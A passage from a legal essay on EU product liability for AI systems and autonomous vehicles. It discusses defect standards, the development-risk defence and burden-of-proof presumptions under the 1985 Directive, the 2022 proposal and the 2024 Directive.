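Pure strict liability works best when a machine does physical damage, because causation is easy to state, as when a lawnmower cuts someone. A diagnostic program that misses a tumour did not cause the tumour, so the patient can explain her complaint only by saying what a proper program would have found. She therefore needs a standard of performance even if the law no longer uses the word "defect". This is a good reason to treat road vehicles and medical software differently rather than apply one rule to all AI. Soyer and Tettenborn, in *Artificial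 intelligence and civil liability*, instead distinguish by type of harm, proposing strict liability for death and personal injury, a special fault-based regime for harm to dignity or reputation, and no new rules for other losses.

### What the 2022 proposal and the 2024 Directive chose

The Commission kept the requirement of a defect and left aside both the Parliament's operator liability and a pure strict liability of manufacturers. Under its 2022 proposal, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. The proposal added several circumstances for courts to consider:

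- the effect of the product's ability to continue learning after its release;
- the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it;
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity;
- interventions by safety authorities, such as recalls.

Some of these additions mainly confirm existing law. Wagner points out, in connection with the factor on other products, that the German Federal Court of Justice held a motorcycle manufacturer responsible in 1986 for an accident caused by a fairing the rider had added. The factor on continued learning was more ambiguous, because a claimant could argue that a manufacturer should control what its product learns, while the manufacturer could reply that the public knows such products change. A recital in the 2024 Directive favours the claimant, since it provides that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected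 behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The factor on safety requirements comes closest to Amato's interest in harmonised technical standards. Koch and colleagues had observed that the more precisely the law defines technical requirements in advance, the more easily claimants can prove a defect. A regulator could set a maximum accident rate or prescribe a test with parked emergency vehicles, which would give courts a specific standard to apply. Compliance would not necessarily protect the manufacturer, since a court may still find that the public was entitled to expect more.

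Neither text names a standard of comparison for autonomous systems. A court may still look to careful drivers, the fleet's accident record or rival products. But the legislature limited the comparison with the best algorithm. Under the 1985 Directive, a product was not defective merely because a better one came onto the market later. The proposal and the 2024 Directive extend this to better products already on the market. Fleet B would therefore not be defective simply because Fleet A exists, though a claimant could use Fleet A as evidence that a safer design was feasible. A recital also draws on the idea behind *Boston Scientific* and allows a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Its example is life-sustaining medical devices, and it does not mention accident statistics.

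The Parliament and the Council added that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety required by EU or national law. Wagner thinks this changes nothing. He gives the example of a diesel car that breaks emissions rules and is then involved in a collision. The breach did not make the collision more likely, so it would be bizarre to hold the manufacturer liable because of the breach.

He reads the definition's references to the public at large and to an objective analysis as compatible with the risk/utility test, and he describes product liability as a hybrid of strict and fault-based liability. For design defects, the court still examines the manufacturer's choices much as it would in a negligence case. He supports the decision to focus on manufacturers but regrets that the legislature had no time to revisit the foundations of product liability.

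Borghetti later became more critical of the Directive in general, although he had served as a reporter for the European Law Institute's favourable response to the proposal. *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* (Borghetti 2023) calls for more drastic changes than those in the planned reform if the Directive is to protect consumers effectively. He would make suppliers and online platforms liable as a matter of principle, and reconsider both the development-risk defence and the long-stop period for bodily injury. These changes would apply to all products and do not answer the question he raised in 2019. Until the Court of Justice decides which test the new definition requires, a German court could weigh the cost of improving Fleet B while a French court refuses to do so.

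## Undiscoverable defects and the burden of proof

An injured person can lose a product liability claim even if the product was defective. She may be unable to prove the defect, or the producer may show that nobody could have discovered it. Learning systems make both outcomes more likely, because even their developers cannot always predict or explain what they do.

### The development-risk defence

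The development-risk defence in Article 7(e) of the 1985 Directive depends on what people could know when the producer put the product into circulation. The injured person therefore bears the risk that something new turns out to be dangerous.

Legislators disagreed about this defence from the start. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024), Izquierdo Grau connects the dispute with thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. The Commission's 1976 draft made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, but in 1979 the Parliament asked for an exemption. As a compromise, Article 7(e) contains the exemption and Article 15(1)(b) lets member states exclude it. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products, Spain for medicines and food, Germany for pharmaceuticals, and France for products derived from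 the human body. A patient harmed by a new medicine might therefore have a claim in Spain but not in Italy.

The leading judgment on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. Under the British statute, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a firm could escape liability by taking its industry's usual precautions.

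The European Court of Justice held that the standard is objective, so neither the producer's actual knowledge nor the customs of its industry matter. The producer must show that even the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect. The Court still dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the statute differently.

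The Court of Justice left national courts to work out what "accessible" means. Advocate General Tesauro thought a European producer could not be expected to know of work by a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in Chinese in a local journal. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation now makes such ignorance harder to excuse. If a university had published a method for finding a fault, a carmaker certainly could not defend itself by showing that none of its competitors tested for it.

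### Is unexpected behaviour an undiscoverable defect?

A learning system is harder to fit into this scheme than a drug with a side effect because data from outside can change how the system behaves (Zech 2020, in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz*). Suppose an autonomous car fails to brake for a pedestrian with a large umbrella because its training data included too few people with umbrellas, and nobody at the carmaker knew of this weakness. The carmaker has a defence if a court regards the weakness as a specific fault that nobody could have found, but not if the court regards it as just another example of the well-known tendency of trained systems to fail in unexpected ways.

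In *Product liability for autonomous vehicles*, which builds on his chapter in the volume, Koch (2019) writes of self-driving cars that "it is predictable that it will be unpredictable". He was discussing how much safety people may expect, but the remark also contains the main argument against the defence, which is that a firm accepts the risk when it sells a machine knowing that it will sometimes do something surprising. Izquierdo Grau finds that most of the few scholars who have considered the question, including Borghetti, would deny the defence for this reason. Izquierdo Grau adds that a car's decisions are less unpredictable than they seem, because they draw on the experience of the whole fleet. This is less persuasive, since more data makes failures rarer but does not reveal the ones that remain.

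By contrast, Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, whom Izquierdo Grau quotes, expected the defence to play a key role for automated vehicles, especially those with learning algorithms, although its requirements are very high. The best argument for their view is that an engineer can repair only particular faults, not "unpredictability", and knowing in general that faults exist does not help her find them.

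National courts had already disagreed about a similar problem with infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority*, the English High Court also refused the defence, because doctors knew of the risk even though they could not tell which bags were infected. Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence for blood that carried HIV, because no test could detect such a recent infection. The carmaker would be liable for the umbrella accident under the English approach, because it knew that such failures occurred, but under the Dutch approach it could still argue that nobody could have found this one.

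Even then the carmaker would probably lose. The defence in Article 7(e) depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not on whether anyone foresaw it, and the carmaker could have used existing knowledge to simulate pedestrians with umbrellas. The defence would be more plausible if no available test could have exposed the fault. If the car was safe at first and learned the dangerous behaviour on the road, its maker would rely mainly on the later-defect defence.

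The development-risk defence was not a main subject in Münster, and no chapter or section heading in the volume names it. In the introduction, Lohsse and colleagues ask whether someone who has done everything possible, such as meeting all safety standards or installing all updates, should escape liability. They note that the question matters particularly for self-learning systems whose behaviour nobody could foresee when the systems went on sale, but they do not answer it.

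### From abolition to a national option

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies considered the risk known. It would have denied producers the development risk defence for emerging digital technologies where they could predict that unforeseen developments might occur. Polat adds in *Defectiveness of Autonomous Systems and Development Risk Defence* that autonomous systems are unfinished when they go on sale, so the producer has to keep testing them.

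In 2022 the European Commission proposed to keep the defence, as most respondents to its consultation wanted. Its impact assessment had considered abolition only as part of a larger option that also reversed the burden of proof, so the Commission did not compare the costs and benefits of abolishing the defence alone. It also proposed to end the member states' right to exclude the defence, so that manufacturers would face the same conditions and consumers would have the same protection throughout the EU. This would have given Spanish patients less protection than before.

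The proposal narrowed the defence in one respect, because courts would consider the knowledge available while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, as well as at the time of sale. If researchers published the umbrella problem a year after the car went on sale, a carmaker that was still supplying updates could not easily use the defence for later accidents. But the text joined the possible times with "or", so it is open to argument which of them counts.

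In June 2023 the Council asked to restore the national option, and Article 18 of the 2024 Directive does so with conditions. A state may keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It may introduce a new one only for specific categories of products, and only if the measure is proportionate and justified by the public interest. The state must also wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion.

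Izquierdo Grau, who commented on the Council's text before its adoption, criticised it for letting each member state decide whether the defence covers AI, since a manufacturer might then have it in one country and not in another. He considers the defence extremely difficult to apply to AI at all, and would have abolished it for such products or interpreted it very restrictively. He also expected the Commission's opinions to keep national laws uniform, but a state that disagrees with an opinion can ignore it.

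### How often proof defeats claims

Courts have seldom had to rule on the development-risk defence, but problems of proof are common. In the Commission's 2018 evaluation, 53 per cent of rejected claims failed because the injured person could not prove the defect or its link with the damage. Since injured people won about 60 per cent of the recorded cases, these problems of proof decided roughly one case in five.

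This figure could overstate the problem or understate it. Some claimants failed to prove a defect because there was none, and the rule then worked as intended. Other injured people never sued because they could not afford an expert. The figure also comes almost entirely from conventional products.

In the European Commission's later consultation, 77 per cent of respondents thought that technically complex products made it difficult for injured people to prove their case. The share was 95 per cent among consumer organisations, non-governmental organisations and members of the public, but 38 per cent among business and industry organisations.

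According to Koch, autonomous vehicles make proof harder because a car's behaviour depends on data from roads, satellites and other cars, and because suppliers may send updates directly to the vehicle without involving the manufacturer. Even if an investigator traces an accident to the car, it may remain unclear whether the problem was there from the beginning.

### Recorded data and the case for waiting

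In "Robot Liability", Wagner advised against changing the burden of proof too early. Investigators of a conventional car accident rely on skid marks and witnesses, but an autonomous car can also record what it did. If these records make accidents easier to reconstruct, claimants may need less help than lawyers assume. If proof were still too difficult, he would consider reversing the burden.

His example of access to such data is section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act, added in 2017. A car with a highly or fully automated driving function must store its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The keeper must ensure that an injured person receives the data if she can credibly show that she needs them for a claim.

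This information can show that the system was driving, but not what the sensors detected or why the car failed to brake. It is therefore more useful against a driver who blames the car than against a manufacturer who denies a defect. Koch also expects recorded data to help, but notes that the producer is still best able to interpret them.

Koch nevertheless opposes reversing the burden of proving a defect, which he calls "reallocating the overall risk in disguise". If nobody can explain an accident, the party with the burden of proof loses, so moving the burden to producers makes them pay for unexplained accidents. Koch thinks the legislature should first decide whether producers or keepers ought to bear that risk.

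*Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, a study of the German system, favours earlier action and recommends making product defects easier to prove. It warns that motor insurers may lack the engineering knowledge to recover their payments from manufacturers, and that they have little incentive to try, because shifting accident costs to manufacturers on a large scale would shrink the motor insurance business. This is a serious objection to waiting, since the lack of successful claims might reflect the insurers' reluctance rather than the safety of the cars.

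### Unbundled products and causation

Wagner does not think reversing the burden of proof would solve the problem of unbundled products, such as a robotic lawnmower that runs another firm's navigation software. Suppose the mower injures a neighbour. A reversal would help her if she knew the software had caused the accident but could not say what was wrong with it. But in this case she does not know whether the cause was the mower, the software, the combination of the two or a setting the owner changed.

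If the reversal of the burden of proof covers only the defect, the injured person still has to prove which of the two firms' products caused her injury. If it also covers causation, she can sue both firms, but each may be able to prove that its own product works properly with the equipment it was designed for. A firm that cannot prove this may have to pay for another firm's mistake.

Miquel Martín-Casals of Girona wrote the volume's chapter on causation. According to the table of contents, it covers ways of easing the burden of proof and compares all-or-nothing liability with proportional liability. If a court considers it 60 per cent likely that the software caused the neighbour's injury, she receives either full damages or nothing under all-or-nothing liability, depending on the national standard of proof. Under proportional liability, the software firm would pay 60 per cent of her loss.

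The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies suggested a different solution for firms that cooperate. If firms supply parts of one commercial and technological unit, all of them should be liable when the victim can show that at least one part caused the damage. Joint marketing, technical interdependence and exclusive compatibility would indicate such a unit. The neighbour could use this rule if the two firms sold the mower and software as a package, but probably not if the owner had found the software himself.

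### From reversal to presumptions

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted victims to generally still have to prove what had caused their harm. Courts could ease this burden after considering, among other things, how likely it was that the technology had contributed, whether anyone could still trace its internal processes, and how serious the harm was. Once the victim had proved causation, the burden of proving the defect could move to the producer. The Commission replaced this reversal with a duty to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions.

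| | Expert Group, 2019 | 2022 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of defect is too difficult | The producer must disprove the defect if proof involves disproportionate difficulty or cost | The court presumes a defect if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the product contributed to the damage and a defect is likely |
| Causation | The victim proves it, but the court may ease the burden | The court presumes it if the damage is typical of the proven defect, or in complex cases if it is likely |
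| Records | The producer must build in logging where appropriate; missing or withheld logs lead to a presumption | The defendant must disclose the evidence it has; a refusal leads to a presumption of defect |
| Breach of safety rules | Reversal for defect, causation or fault | Presumption of defect |
| Obvious malfunction | No separate rule | Presumption of defect |

A reversal of the burden of proof and a rebuttable presumption have the same effect once they apply, because the manufacturer then has to disprove the point. They differ in what the victim must show first. In a complex case, the Expert Group would have required evidence that proof was too difficult or expensive, but the Commission also required evidence that a defect was likely.

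The difference on records could matter even more. A carmaker that recorded nothing would face a presumption for missing logs under the Expert Group's plan. It would not face one on that ground under the proposal, because it would have nothing to disclose. Separate EU safety laws, including those for new cars and high-risk AI systems, impose duties to record data.

The European Commission rejected a full reversal of the burden of proof because it would expose manufacturers to much higher liability risks, which could hamper innovation and raise prices. It estimated that its preferred measures on proof, time limits and small claims would increase annual compensation by between €0.20 million and €43.54 million. The upper figure is more than 200 times the lower one, so the Commission evidently had little idea how many more claims would succeed.

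### One accident under three rules

Suppose the pedestrian with the umbrella sues the carmaker. The car's records show that the automated system was driving and did not brake, but they do not show why.

Under the 1985 Directive, the claimant has to prove that the system was defective. She does not always need direct scientific proof, because the Court of Justice held in *Sanofi Pasteur* (C-621/15, 2017) that a national court may rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence. Several similar accidents might be enough. But the Directive gives her no right to see the carmaker's test results or accident reports, so she depends on national procedure to find out whether such accidents occurred. She loses if her expert cannot explain the failure and there is no other evidence of a defect.

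If the burden of proof were fully reversed, the injured person would have to show that the car had injured her, and the carmaker would have to prove that the car was not defective or that any defect did not cause the injury. An unexplained failure would therefore count against the carmaker. The carmaker could still win with the fleet's good safety record if the court accepted that as evidence of adequate safety. The court would still have to decide how safe the car had to be, because the reversal would settle only who loses when the facts are unclear.

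Under the 2022 proposal, she would first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, while protecting its trade secrets. The court would presume a defect if the carmaker refused, or if the documents showed that the car had breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such accidents.

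If the carmaker had complied with every requirement, the pedestrian could argue that driving into a visible person is an obvious malfunction. The carmaker might reply that heavy rain and her unusual outline made her difficult to detect. She would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases. Since the car clearly contributed to the harm, she would need to show that proving the defect was excessively difficult and that a defect was likely. Disclosed reports of earlier failures with umbrellas would probably be enough. Without such reports, she might lose, although she would have won under a full reversal of the burden of proof.

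The 2024 Directive follows the same scheme with several changes. The presumption for complex cases no longer separately requires that the product contributed to the damage. Courts may require the parties to present disclosed evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which helps a claimant who would otherwise receive thousands of pages of data. Defendants can also obtain evidence from the claimant. Under a recital, someone suing over an AI system need not explain its specific characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

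### Objections from both sides

Manufacturers can object that this approach is close to the reversal of the burden of proof that the European Commission rejected. Nearly every claim about a learning system involves technical complexity, so the presumption may become the normal rule for AI. Disclosure also puts valuable test data at risk, even in claims that eventually fail. Industry groups had told the Commission that they preferred disclosure and limited help with proof to a full reversal, which they considered radical. How far such help differs from a full reversal will depend on how strictly courts interpret "likely".

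German courts normally require a judge to be convinced of a disputed fact, so a presumption that requires only likelihood makes proof easier for claimants there. In a country where claimants already win if their version is more likely than not, the presumption may add very little. A claimant also needs an expert to interpret whatever the carmaker discloses, and that expense may exceed the value of a small claim.

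Andrea Bertolini's 2025 study for the European Parliament goes further and argues for strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. The pedestrian would then have to prove neither a defect nor which supplier was responsible for it. This deals with unbundled products better than presumptions do, because the operator would have to work out each supplier's responsibility after paying her. But it would help only victims of systems the law classifies as high-risk, which might not include a neighbour injured by an ordinary robotic lawnmower.
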